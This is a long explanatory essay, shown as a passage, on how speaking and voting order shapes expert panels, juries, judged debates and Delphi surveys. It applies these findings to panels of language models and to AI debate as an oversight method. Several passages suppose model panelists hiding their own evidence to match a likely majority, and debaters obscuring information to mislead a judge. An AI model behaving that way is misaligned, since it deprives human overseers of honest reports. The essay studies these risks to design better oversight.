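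These motives can discourage honesty. Suppose a panel reviewing a software change has heard enough to put the chance that it is safe at 80%. The next reviewer, whose clues are right 70% of the time, has a clue pointing to harm. Even with that clue, the change is 63% likely to be safe, so a warning would probably make the reviewer look wrong later. The reviewer says "safe" instead, and the panel never learns of the clue. A reviewer whose clues are right 70% of the time reports them honestly only while the evidence so far puts the chance that the change is safe between 30% and 70%.

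Experts who only wanted their own statement to be correct would behave the same way, so the arithmetic is the same as in an information cascade. Ottaviani and Sørensen's main addition is to vary the experts' accuracy and ask which speaking order loses the least information.

For example, three reviewers, A, B and C, judge a change that is equally likely to be safe or harmful, using separate clues that are right 70%, 75% and 80% of the time. Any two clues that agree outweigh the third, so the best possible decision is to follow the majority, which is right 84.5% of the time. If C speaks first, the shared belief moves to 80%, beyond the accuracy of either colleague, so both repeat what C said and the panel is right only 80% of the time. If A speaks first, the belief moves only to 70%, so B still reports honestly and the panel reaches the majority decision. C decides when A and B disagree, and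 when they agree, the odds are already 7 to 1, so C's clue should not change the decision anyway.

| Speaking order | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 84.5% |
| A, C, B | 84.5% |
| B, C, A | 84.5% |
| B, A, C | 80% |
| C, A, B | 80% |
| C, B, A | 80% |

The panel does well whenever the second speaker is more accurate than the first. The speaking order doesn't have to follow strict seniority, since C can speak second. If only A and C were on the panel, the decision would follow C's clue in either order.

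Junior-first order can fail with four experts. In an example from Ottaviani and Sørensen, the experts are right 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5% and 83.3% of the time, and speak in that order. If the first two agree, the odds are 3 to 1 that they are right. The third expert's clue can shift those odds only by a factor of 2.8, so the third repeats their answer whatever the clue. The fourth expert's clue can shift the odds by a factor of 5, so the fourth speaks honestly and prevails, even when the third's clue matched the first two and the three together should have outweighed the fourth. The panel follows its best member in every case and is right 83.3% of the time. If the last two experts swap places, accuracy rises to 85.3%.

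No speaking order reveals all the information the decision-maker needs when five experts are nearly equally accurate. Once the first two agree, none of the other three is willing to disagree, even if all three of their clues point the other way. Choosing each speaker after hearing the previous one doesn't solve this problem.

Improving some experts can make a committee's decision worse. Ottaviani and Sørensen measure an expert's strength by the logarithm of the odds that the expert's clue is right, so the strengths of agreeing clues add and those of opposing clues subtract. In one example, five experts have strengths of about 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the best order starts with the two strongest. If the 7 says "safe", the 6 says "harmful" and one of the 4s says "safe", the lead for safety is just under 5, and the expert with strength 5 can still report honestly. If both 4s are very slightly better,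 the lead is just over 5, and neither the 5 nor the remaining 4 reports its own clue. The committee then chooses "safe" even if the clues pointing to harm have a combined strength of 15 and those pointing to safety only 11. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no other speaking order makes up for the loss.

In all these examples, the simplest remedy is to have the experts report to the decision-maker simultaneously. They then all report honestly if the two possibilities start out equally likely, but may not if one is more likely. Suppose three in four software changes are safe. Reviewer A, who is right 70% of the time, will say "safe" when reporting simultaneously, whatever its clue is. The panel is left with C's clue and is right 80% of the time. If C speaks first and says "harmful", the chance that the change is safe drops to 43%, and A has no reason to hide its clue. Overall accuracy rises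 to 84.5%, so the senior has to go first here. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that it may be best to let a few people speak openly until the question looks evenly balanced, and then collect the remaining opinions simultaneously.

Speaking in turn can also help if experts know how good they are. A weak expert is then tempted to agree with the previous speaker, so an expert who disagrees is more likely to have strong evidence. Listeners can't draw this inference when experts report simultaneously.

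A language model has no career to protect, but training could give it a similar incentive. Scoring each panel member's own answer against the truth would be enough, because agreeing with a probably correct majority would then be the best policy. Ranking the members against one another could have the opposite effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that experts who compete for rank may gamble on contradicting a unanimous group, since being the only one who was right would put them ahead of everyone. The panel would also need information about each member's accuracy. Developers can withhold this by removing the models' names from the transcript, although a model might recognise a stronger model by its writing.

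### Voters who care only about the result

Developers could also reward every panel member for the group's decision instead of for its own vote. Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, studied voters with this incentive and found that the order of voting need not matter. Their main theorem covers votes between two options by people whose private information is equally good. If all of them use the same strategy for voting based on that information, and nobody would gain by abandoning it alone when all vote at once, then nobody would gain by abandoning it alone when they vote in sequence, whatever the order.

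The result assumes that voters are strategic, meaning that they consider only the situations in which their own vote decides the outcome. Consider a panel of five reviewers, each right 70% of the time, that decides by majority. The first two have voted "safe", and the third has a clue pointing to harm. In a cascade, the third follows them and votes "safe". If the third is strategic, it considers only the case in which the last two both vote "harmful", since its vote can't matter otherwise. If everyone else votes with their clues, there are then two clues on each side, so the third breaks the tie with its own clue and votes "harmful". When all the reviewers reason this way, the panel is right 83.7% of the time, the same as with secret ballots, compared with about 75% in a cascade.

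Later voters know more than earlier ones, but the extra information doesn't help them. A voter in a simultaneous vote already assumes that the others are evenly split, and seeing some of their votes adds nothing to that assumption.

The theorem shows that people can still vote well when they vote in sequence, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Dekel and Piccione cite work by Mark Fey and Jörgen Wit on a second equilibrium, in which people vote according to their own clues until one side leads by two, and then everyone else votes for that side. Nobody can improve the result alone, because a single vote against the leading side doesn't change the outcome. Sharing a reward therefore gives models a reason to vote independently, but training could still settle on the worse habit of following the leading side.

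Order matters even less if a decision requires unanimity. A reviewer's approval then affects the decision only if all the others approve, so the reviewer can assume that they do and learns nothing from seeing their approvals. Dekel and Piccione show that essentially all equilibria are the same for every voting order, even if some voters are better informed. A company that releases a software change only when every reviewer approves it would not need to worry about the order if the reviewers reason strategically and see only votes from one another.

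Under majority rule, the main theorem fails when voters have unequal information, because it then matters who cast which vote. For voters with a common goal and two possible clues, Dekel and Piccione report that the better informed should vote earlier when the voters' information can be strictly ranked by quality. They add that examples in which the best-informed voter should not go first are easy to construct, and they doubt that any general rule exists. When experts care about their reputation, the better informed should usually speak later. In Xu and colleagues' study, groups of language models were slightly more accurate when the strong model went first, but this does not show that the models reasoned about when their votes would count.

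### Two opponents and a busy listener

In judged debate, by contrast, both speakers may know the answer, but one wants the judge to get it wrong. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked which debate rules help a listener who has time for only two arguments.

In their model, the right decision depends on five facts, each of which favours one side. The side with at least three facts in its favour should win. Both debaters know all five, but the listener knows none. A debater can reveal only facts that favour its own side, and cannot lie about them. There are 32 possible combinations of facts, and the listener wants a rule that gives the wrong verdict in as few of them as possible.

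| Format | Fewest possible errors in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two facts | 4 |
| Both present one fact simultaneously | 5, on average |
| One presents a fact and the other replies | 3 |

The best format is the one with a reply, but only if the listener treats some replies as stronger than others. Here is a rule that makes just three errors:

| First debater's fact | Replies that defeat it |
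|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

All five facts carry equal weight, but only fact 2 answers fact 1. A second debater that had fact 2 would use it to answer fact 1, so the listener can infer from any other reply that fact 2 favours the first debater. The first debater's best strategy is to open with a fact that the opponent cannot answer.

Under this rule, neither fact 1 nor fact 3 defeats the other, so whoever speaks first wins an exchange of those two facts. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has pairs like this. An order effect can therefore be part of the best available way to judge a debate. This result also means that a position swap can be misleading for debate transcripts, because a reply means something different once it becomes the opening statement.

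People seem to have a similar intuition about replies. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, against an opponent who had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students could cite an improvement in only one of four cities: Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila. In a second group of 62, whose opponent cited Amsterdam, 78% chose Brussels. An improvement in the nearest city is no better as evidence than one elsewhere, but leaving that city out looks like a concession.

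Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate with no errors, which allows the first debater to claim more than it proves. The first debater names three facts that it says are in its favour. The second wins if it can show that any one of them is not, so the listener checks at most one fact. A side can name three facts that survive this challenge if and only if it has a true majority.

The second debater can reliably expose a lie only because it sees the first debater's claim before replying. Suppose the first debater has two facts in its favour and has to lie about a third. Without seeing the claim, the second debater would have to guess which of the three facts to reveal, and a careful liar would go undetected two times out of three.

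### Finding the weak step

The complexity argument for AI debate uses the same idea over many turns. Suppose Alice, an AI debater, claims to know the sum of 1,024 numbers, Bob thinks her sum is wrong, and the judge has time to look up only one of the numbers. Alice states the sum of each half of the list, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this with that half until a single number is left, which takes ten exchanges. If Alice's original total was wrong, at least one of her two half sums must be wrong too, and the same holds at every later step. Bob can therefore follow the error down to a number that the judge can check, whereas he will find no error if Alice told the truth throughout.

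Bob's advantage comes from being able to respond to what Alice says. If he had to write down all ten choices in advance and Alice knew them, she could move the error into the other half each time. Even if she didn't know them, he would catch her only by guessing all ten correctly, a chance of 1 in 1,024.

The harder questions that Irving and colleagues had in mind have a similar structure. White can force a win from a chess position if White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another good move, and so on. A full written proof has to cover every reply, and the number of replies multiplies with each move. In a debate, one side chooses White's moves and the other chooses the replies that look most dangerous to the claim, so the judge reads only one line of play. More turns let the debaters settle claims with more of these alternating steps, so debate can handle questions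 beyond those a judge could settle by checking a single written proof.

The theory assumes that debaters find the best available move, which is a lot to assume of language models. The procedure fails if Bob doesn't notice which half is wrong. The judge must also be able to tell whether Alice's two halves add up to the total she gave. That is easy for a sum but much harder for an argument about whether some code is safe.

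In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) model AI debate as a formal game in which the debaters choose their answers simultaneously and then argue in turn. They concentrate on a simple version in which each argument reveals one fact, and the judge will hear only a limited number of facts and can personally check only one. They leave false statements about the facts out of the analysis because a debater gains nothing by lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and punish it. This reasoning is weaker for the last turn, when the opponent can no longer reply and the judge would have to pick the right statement to check unaided. They also choose the first speaker at random, which puts the debaters on an equal footing when they choose their answers, though one of them still speaks last in any given debate.

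### Replies that obscure

The second speaker may prefer to confuse the judge instead of correcting the first speaker. *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) compares two versions of a debate model. In one, the second debater can only add information to what the first revealed. In the other, the second debater can only make that information less clear, for example by casting doubt on it. When one side's gain is the other's loss, the audience learns everything in the first version and nothing in the second.

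This is because either side can enforce the extreme outcome. If both can add information, a debater who would do better with a fully informed audience can reveal everything. Each side can therefore get at least what full disclosure would give it, and because their interests are opposed, neither can get more. If the reply can only obscure, the same reasoning applies to an audience that knows nothing. The first debater can't compensate by revealing more at the start, since the second can obscure that too.

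A judged debate between language models usually has strictly opposed rewards, so these extreme results are relevant to it. But the theoretical model also assumes that debaters can commit in advance to how they will reveal or obscure information, and that the audience draws the correct conclusions from whatever it receives. A written transcript makes obscuring harder, because Alice's words stay on the page after Bob replies. The debate is close to the version with added information if the judge can reread her words and check the disputed step, and closer to the version with obscured information if the judge loses track of the argument in a long, confident reply.

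Replying can be an advantage even when neither side can obscure anything. *The first and last word in debates* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2020) models a trial in which each side presents evidence once, before a judge with perfect memory and no tendency to anchor. If both sides have the same witnesses, neither ever prefers to go first, and sometimes a side prefers to go second. The second side can present whatever the first leaves out, so the first cannot do better than if the judge had seen everything.

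In one of their examples, a prosecutor who goes second can win a conviction without showing any proof. A prosecutor who goes first has to present direct proof of guilt whenever it is available, because the judge would otherwise acquit. One who goes second can hold back any proof and produce it only if the defendant tries a different defence. This threat can lead guilty and innocent defendants to use the same defence, and the judge, unable to tell them apart, may convict both.

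Going first can be an advantage when the two sides have different evidence. A side that replies will choose whatever works best in the case at hand. The judge knows this, which can change how the judge interprets that side's evidence in other cases. Going first can work like committing to a fixed plan, which avoids this problem. In D'Agostino and Seidmann's terms, two copies of a language model with the same documents nearly share their witnesses, so neither should want to go first, though two models with different search tools might.

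### The cost of removing the order

Having everyone write at once prevents later speakers from copying earlier ones, but also from responding to them. This loss is often small for a panel whose members each hold a separate clue, and in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model the experts lose nothing when the question starts out evenly balanced. In a debate over a long calculation, however, debaters expose errors by replying to the previous statement, which a single simultaneous exchange would prevent.

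If debaters speak simultaneously over several rounds, they can still reply to each other, but only a round later. For example, Alice divides the sum in one round, and Bob picks a half in the next. The debate needs about twice as many rounds, and both debaters can make unanswered claims in the last one, whereas only the final speaker can do so when they take turns.

The debate over the sum suggests a way to keep the reply while limiting the last speaker's power. Bob moves last, but he can only point to a number that Alice has already stated, and the judge can check that number. This is harder to arrange when the debaters write freely, because the judge would have to recognise and disregard any new claim in the closing speech.

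## Experiments on juries and courtrooms

Dekel and Piccione proved that people who share a goal can vote as well in turn as simultaneously, but not that they will. Anderson, Holt and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*, tested this with groups of twelve students. In each round the experimenters secretly chose a red or a blue cup, and each student privately saw one marble from it. The marble's colour matched the cup's three times out of four. The group then voted on which cup it was. Red stood for guilt and blue for innocence, though the students heard nothing about juries. Each student earned $4 if the group was right, $2 if it acquitted the guilty and nothing if it convicted the innocent.

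Ten groups voted one by one in an order that changed at random every round, with each member hearing the earlier votes. Six groups voted simultaneously. Conviction required all twelve votes in half of the rounds and ten in the other half.

| Votes needed and method | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve, in turn | 17 of 52 | 4 of 48 | 61 of 100 |
| Twelve, simultaneous | 0 of 21 | 0 of 39 | 39 of 60 |
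| Ten, in turn | 36 of 54 | 7 of 46 | 75 of 100 |
| Ten, simultaneous | 2 of 32 | 0 of 28 | 30 of 60 |

Groups that voted in turn were right 68% of the time, compared with 57.5% for groups that voted simultaneously, but also made all eleven wrongful convictions. The simultaneous groups convicted only twice in 120 rounds, so they had little chance of convicting an innocent person and were right mainly when the defendant was innocent.

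Anderson and colleagues conclude that voting in turn "does not necessarily improve the outcome", partly because groups that voted simultaneously did slightly better when verdicts had to be unanimous. They were right 65% of the time, against 61% for groups that voted in turn. But the simultaneous groups acquitted everyone, so their 65% is the share of rounds in which the experimenters had chosen the blue cup. If half the defendants had been guilty, the error rates in the table imply that voting in turn would have been right about 69% of the time, and simultaneous voting about 52%.

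Out of 100 guilty and 100 innocent defendants, voting in turn would convict about 46 more of the guilty and 12 more of the innocent than a simultaneous vote would. It is therefore the better method unless a wrongful conviction is at least four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Anyone who accepts the legal maxim that ten guilty people should go free before one innocent suffers would prefer the simultaneous vote. For a panel of models that needs near-unanimous support to approve a software change, approving the change corresponds to convicting a defendant. If the models behaved like these students, voting in turn would let through more safe changes and more harmful ones.

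The gain in accuracy doesn't show that voting in turn made better use of the evidence, because the voting rules were very demanding. When the defendant was guilty, all twelve marbles pointed to guilt only 3% of the time, and at least ten did so 39% of the time. Voting in turn helped groups reach the required number of guilty votes because students whose own marble pointed to innocence joined the guilty votes they had heard. Under unanimity, these students voted guilty 56% of the time, compared with 19% in simultaneous votes. If twelve people voted honestly in secret and seven votes were enough to convict, the verdict would be right about 97% of the time.

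Students gave their own marble much more weight than any single vote. Under the ten-vote rule, a red marble raised the chance of a guilty vote by about 39 percentage points, and each earlier guilty vote raised it by about 5. But the effects of earlier votes added up, and students copied guilty votes far more readily than votes to acquit. When earlier guilty votes outweighed a blue marble, students voted guilty 64% of the time under the ten-vote rule and 83% under unanimity. When earlier votes to acquit outweighed a red marble, only 6 of 41 students voted to acquit.

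In one round, the first four students each saw a blue marble, which was evidence of innocence, but voted guilty. The other eight also voted guilty, so the group unanimously convicted an innocent defendant. Eight of the twelve marbles were blue, and together the twelve made innocence 81 times as likely as guilt. When a conviction must be unanimous, early voters may feel safe voting guilty because anyone later can still block it.

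The theory of strategic voting predicts that people with a blue marble will vote guilty 72% of the time under unanimity, since their vote matters only if all the others vote guilty. The students came closer to this rate when they voted in turn. Anderson and colleagues suggest that few people realize this when everyone votes at once, but someone who has just heard eleven guilty votes can see that their own vote decides the verdict.

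A preliminary vote can show people how others lean without making anyone go first. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey in which groups held a straw poll before the real vote. About 90% of participants voted with their private clue in the poll, and when the poll wasn't tied, they followed its result 83% of the time in the real vote. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* argues that seeing other people's votes does harm rather than good if group members haven't first voted independently.

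### The first juror to disagree

Discussion among jurors might undo the effects of voting order. James Davis and his colleagues tested this in *Effects of Straw Polls on Group Decision Making* (1988) with mock juries of six, three of whom favoured conviction and three acquittal. Some juries voted simultaneously. In the others, jurors announced their votes one at a time, starting with all three members of one side, so the fourth juror had to be the first to disagree.

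*Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies, reports that when jurors were polled one at a time before any discussion, a fourth juror who favoured acquittal was five times as likely to switch as a similar juror in a simultaneous vote. This effect disappeared when the poll came after five minutes of discussion. A fourth juror who favoured conviction, however, was unusually likely to switch at both times, and more so after the discussion. Devine and colleagues think that a norm of leniency emerges as jurors talk, which would make it easier to give up a vote to convict than a vote to acquit.

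Voting order affected the final verdicts less than it affected the fourth juror's vote. Juries acquitted 75% of the time when the not-guilty side voted first, 69% when everyone voted simultaneously, and 61% when the guilty side voted first.

These results were measured under an extreme arrangement. If six jurors who are split three to three vote in random order, the first three votes agree only one time in ten. Otherwise, someone dissents by the second or third vote, so the average effect of voting order in evenly split juries should be well below the 14-point difference between the two extremes.

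Devine and colleagues consider the evidence strong that polling order changes jurors' votes, but say that its effect on verdicts is "not yet clear". In the mock-jury experiments they pooled, six-person juries that started three to three convicted 15% of the time, while those that started four to two for conviction convicted 45% of the time. The fourth juror's switch may not raise the risk of conviction by that much, because a juror who gives in during a public poll may still have doubts and return to them in discussion, unlike one who favoured conviction from the start.

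In *Some Social Mechanics of Group Decision Making* (1989), Davis, Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues studied juries split four to two. If both members of the minority vote first, the third juror, who belongs to the majority, has heard only opposing votes. Jurors in this position changed their votes much more often than similar jurors in simultaneous polls. The researchers call this misleading early lead a local majority. Devine and colleagues suggest that a foreperson could create one by starting the poll with jurors known to agree, though the experiments did not test this.

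Another way to create a local majority is to have people meet in smaller groups first. Kameda and Sugimori (1995) gave a capital case to six-person juries in which four members started on one side and two on the other. Half the juries first split into groups of three, with both members of the minority in the same group, where they outnumbered the third person two to one. These juries never chose the death penalty and usually failed to agree. Juries that met as a whole from the start usually chose the death penalty.

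In Devine and colleagues' review, real juries were less lenient than mock ones. Among mock juries of six that began evenly split and reached a verdict, 22% convicted. In two field studies of real juries that were evenly split on the first ballot, 5 of 10 juries and about 17 of 24 convicted. The samples are small and the data depend on jurors' later recollections, but the results are a reason not to expect the asymmetry between the two sides to hold outside the laboratory.

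### What a first ballot predicts

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials for *The American Jury* (1966) and found that the side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time. If the ballot itself decided the verdict, the order in which jurors voted would matter a great deal.

But the first ballot and the verdict both depend on the evidence the jurors heard. A strong prosecution case will usually produce both a lopsided first ballot and a conviction, and would probably produce the conviction even if nobody voted until the end. Jurors may also have influenced one another before the first ballot, so that it already reflects some of the discussion. Finally, knowing how the discussion ended may distort a juror's memory of how it began.

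The size of the initial majority also affects the verdict. From the pooled data, Devine and colleagues estimate that a twelve-person jury will probably convict if at least ten jurors favour conviction at the start, and probably acquit if seven or fewer do. With eight or nine, the two verdicts are about equally likely. Even a seven-to-five majority for conviction therefore usually ends in acquittal.

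To find out why majorities usually win, Garold Stasser and colleagues (1984) set up juries with two-thirds majorities and, in some of them, had two members of the majority argue for the other side. The other jurors' views followed the number of arguments for each verdict, not the number of people who had originally favoured it. This suggests that majorities win mainly because more people are producing arguments for them. Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod (1986) found a larger role for faction size when juries decided three charges in a row. What jurors said in the discussion was more useful for predicting the first verdict than the later ones, and Devine and colleagues infer that later votes depended more on pressure from the larger faction.

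Norbert Kerr (1981) tracked jurors' preferences throughout deliberation and found that the first shift predicted the verdict better than the first ballot. Movement towards agreement usually started slowly, sped up and seldom reversed. If a juror makes that first shift by giving in to three opposing votes, as in Davis's experiments, the voting order could start the jury moving in one direction. But Kerr's result is also a correlation, and the side with the better case is more likely to win both the first convert and the verdict.

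Juries differ in how soon they vote. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington observed mock juries for *Inside the Jury* (1983) and found that 28% voted immediately and then organised the discussion around the possible verdicts. Another 35% worked through the evidence before voting, and the rest mixed the two approaches. Devine and colleagues expect an early vote to create factions quickly and put growing pressure on the smaller one. When a jury starts with the evidence, jurors in the minority can find out who agrees with them before the vote.

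These juries chose their own approach, so differences between them may have other causes. For example, a jury whose members already agree has little reason to delay a vote. Kameda (1991) avoided this problem by telling juries which approach to use in a civil case. The approach changed verdicts, but the effect reversed depending on whether the law required both of two conditions for liability or only one. The study therefore doesn't show that either approach generally favours one side.

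The order in which a jury considers questions can matter as much as the order in which its members speak. In a 1984 experiment by Davis and colleagues, juries decided three charges in either descending or ascending order of seriousness. Aggravated battery came second in both orders, but juries convicted on it more often when they had started with the most serious charge. They were also more likely to convict on a later charge if they had convicted on an earlier one. A panel of models that answers several questions in a single discussion could be affected in the same way, even if the speaking order stays the same.

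### The last word in a trial

US federal rules let the prosecution reply to the defence's closing argument, while German law guarantees the defendant the last word. In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) tested whether the order matters, using a mock case about an employee accused of stealing from a company safe.

In the larger of two experiments, 332 participants read the evidence online. They saw each item once and could not go back. Some read the incriminating evidence first, some read the exonerating evidence first, and the rest read a mixture. Engel and colleagues also asked about half of the participants, midway through, which verdict they were leaning towards. For this half, their statistical model gives the following figures:

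| Evidence read first | Leaned towards guilty midway | Final estimate of guilt | Final guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 60% | 45% |
| Exonerating | 12% | 64% | 58% |

The group most inclined to convict at the midpoint was the least likely to convict at the end, which is a recency effect. An earlier experiment with 221 participants compared only the first two orders. It found a smaller difference in verdicts, which could have been due to chance, but a clear difference in the estimated probability of guilt.

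Asking for a provisional verdict had no measurable effect on this pattern. Engel and colleagues conclude that people notice the bias in the evidence they read first and correct for it, but people could also produce the same figures by simply giving more weight to the most recent evidence. Either way, the experiment gives little support to the worry that people who state an early opinion will then stick to it. However, the opinion was private and explicitly non-binding, and a juror who has announced one to eleven others may find it harder to drop.

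There is good evidence that early opinions influence how people read later evidence. In *Biased Interpretation of Evidence by Mock Jurors* (2001), Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo asked mock jurors after each piece of evidence which side it favoured and which side was ahead. Jurors tended to interpret new evidence as favouring whichever side already led. Engel and colleagues found a similar effect when participants rated the strength of comparable evidence twice, first in everyday stories and again after the verdict. The second ratings shifted towards the verdict by about 5% of the scale. This distortion favours the side that goes first, but in their experiments participants also gave recent evidence extra weight, which more than offset that advantage.

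Most studies of legal professionals and law students find that later evidence has more influence. Enescu and Kuhn sent a filmed mock trial to 1,831 Swiss criminal judges and found significantly fewer convictions when an eyewitness for the defence came last. In *Law and order effects*, 407 law students gave more weight to late evidence when they rated the likelihood of guilt, but the order made no difference to how often they convicted. Verdicts are a less sensitive measure because a person's estimate of the likelihood of guilt can shift without crossing their threshold for conviction.

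Results from older experiments are more mixed. Engel and colleagues list several that found primacy, and some of the disagreement may come from when the researchers asked for a judgment. When José Kerstholt and Janet Jackson (1998) had participants reassess the defendant's guilt after each piece of evidence, late evidence always counted for more. When they asked only at the end, late evidence counted for more only if participants had received background information. An AI judge that updates a score after every turn of a debate may therefore show more recency than one that reads the whole debate before scoring it.

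Chester Insko's 1962 experiment suggests that some apparent order effects are really effects of rebuttal. Insko varied whether each side's statement discussed the other side's evidence or only presented its own. The second side had an advantage when only it discussed its opponent's evidence. When only the first side did so, it could have an advantage, provided that participants already knew the facts were in dispute. The side that speaks last usually has more to respond to, so in a real trial the benefit of rebuttal tends to be hard to distinguish from recency.

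Jurors could also form opinions together before the trial is over. Courts traditionally forbid them to discuss the case until they have heard all the evidence, partly so that the side that goes first can't win them over early. Arizona relaxed this rule in 1995 and allowed researchers to run a field experiment that randomly assigned trials to permit or forbid discussion. Hannaford, Hans and Munsterman (2000), in *Permitting Jury Discussions During Trial*, found that judges agreed with the jury about equally often in both groups. That is reassuring, but agreement with the judge is a weak test, because the rate would stay the same if early discussion helped the side that went first in as many trials where the judge favoured it as where the judge didn't.

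### How the first demand reaches the last speaker

In German courts, the prosecution proposes a sentence before the defence does. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack argued in *The Last Word in Court* (2005) that this puts the defence at a disadvantage even though it speaks last. In their experiments, the prosecutor's demand anchored the defence as well as the judge. Lawyers playing the defence asked for longer sentences when the prosecutor had demanded more.

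Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021, *Combined Anchoring*) tested whether the order of the demands also affects a judge who simply hears both. They gave 475 German law students a detailed file on a man who had killed another with a bottle in a bar, and asked them to set the sentence. The prosecution demanded either 8 years and 9 months or 12 years and 9 months, and the defence either 2 years and 3 months or 6 years and 3 months. Half of the students read the prosecution's demand first, and half the defence's.

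Both demands influenced the sentence, but their order had no effect. The results fit best with some students following the prosecution's demand and others the defence's. An average sentence halfway between the demands can therefore wrongly suggest that individual judges compromise. When only one judge decides a case, the sentence may depend heavily on which demand that judge happens to follow.

Imhoff and Nickolaus note that students may have had good reason to consider the demands, since a lawyer's proposal can contain information about what a case deserves. Other experiments ruled out this explanation by using anchors from irrelevant sources, such as a heckler in the courtroom. But many of them also asked judges whether the anchor was too high or too low before they chose a sentence, and in one study the anchoring effect disappeared without that question. Real courts don't normally require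 this comparison, but a prompt that asks a model whether an earlier score was too high would.

The two studies can both be right. Imhoff and Nickolaus wrote the demands in advance, so the defence could not react to the prosecution. If a prosecutor demands 12 years and the defence responds by asking for 4 instead of 2, a judge who settles halfway between them gives 8 years instead of 7. The order then changes the sentence through the defence's demand, even though the judge gives both sides equal weight.

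Developers who test a panel of models or a debate will miss this effect if they only swap the positions of the finished statements, because the first statement has already influenced the second. To detect it, they need the speakers to write their statements again in the other order.

### From jurors to language models

Memory is one reason the human results may not carry over to models. Engel and colleagues' participants could not reread the evidence and gave more weight to what came later, while Imhoff and Nickolaus's students could reread it and showed no order effect. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only a hint that rereading helps. A model judge has the whole transcript in its prompt, which makes its situation closer to that of the students. But access to the text doesn't guarantee that a model weighs it evenly, as Zhang and colleagues showed with lists of answers.

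Social pressure probably explains part of what happened to Davis's fourth juror, who had to contradict three people in the same room. Models don't face that embarrassment, but they learn from text written by people who do, and developers train them to give replies that people like, which may encourage agreement. The increase in switching could therefore be larger or smaller than fivefold in models. A secret ballot hides a juror's vote from the others and their votes from the juror, but for models only hiding the others' votes is likely to matter.

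Juries also have a duty to reach a verdict, and a long deliberation can wear down holdouts. In the pooled experiments, a third of the evenly split six-person juries failed to agree, which courts try to avoid because it may mean a second trial. A program can stop a panel of models after a fixed number of rounds and report a three-to-three split, so a human supervisor knows the question needs a closer look. Models don't get tired, but making them continue until they all agree recreates much of the pressure on the minority.

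Local majorities can mislead AI models as well as people because they arise from the speaking order. When a panel of six is split four to two, a random order puts the two minority members first one time in fifteen, and the third speaker has then heard only the minority view. A model that treats those two votes as a fair sample of the panel will overestimate support for that view, even if it has a perfect memory and no tendency to conform.

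## Experiments on Delphi panels and anonymous group estimates

A panel can avoid being misled by early answers if nobody hears an answer until everyone has given one. The Delphi method does this by having experts answer a survey anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In the experiment described in their 1963 paper, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, they asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

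### One round with five estimates

Suppose five engineers forecast how many hours it will take to move a company's records to a new system. Without seeing each other's answers, they write down 5, 10, 20, 30 and 80. The organiser reports the median, 20, and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, 10 to 30. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which people outside this range have to defend their answers or reconsider them.

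The engineer who said 5 explains that a tool copies most of the records automatically, and the one who said 80 explains that someone will have to remove thousands of duplicates by hand. The organiser passes on both reasons without names and asks everyone for a new number. The engineer who said 10 didn't know about the duplicates and now says 40, while the others keep their answers. The estimates are now 5, 20, 30, 40 and 80, so the median rises to 30. If the organiser stops here, the panel's forecast is 30.

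Dalkey (1969) pointed out in *The Delphi Method* that the median changes only if someone crosses it. If all five engineers had moved halfway towards 20, their answers would have been 12.5, 15, 20, 25 and 50. The panel would have looked much closer to agreement, but its median forecast would still have been 20.

### What each ingredient can prevent

Delphi combines independent first answers, anonymity, controlled feedback and repetition. Because panelists first answer without seeing anyone else's response, the opening round can't produce information cascades or anchoring on the first speaker. These answers also provide a record of what each person thought before hearing from the others.

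Anonymity reduces conformity. A junior panellist can contradict a senior one without either of them knowing it, and anyone can change an answer without embarrassment. But a number or an argument can still influence people who don't know who gave it.

In controlled feedback, the organiser decides what the panellists see. A median counts every answer equally, however confident or talkative its author. Because it is a single number, it also has no reading order, unlike the lists of answers that Zhang and colleagues gave their models. But the median can become an anchor, and written reasons still have to appear in some order.

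Repetition alone doesn't block any order effect. It lets panellists correct their answers when they learn something, but it also gives them another chance to drift towards the group. Everyone answers simultaneously in each round, so nobody answers last. In the averaging model of deliberation, simultaneous updating also removes the first speaker's advantage. The organiser takes the median or average of the final answers, so the panel can reach a result without persuading holdouts.

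### Delphi against meetings and simple averages

Dalkey's team at RAND tested the method in 1968, mostly on students from the University of California, Los Angeles. The questions came from almanacs and had answers the students could estimate but were unlikely to know, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965.

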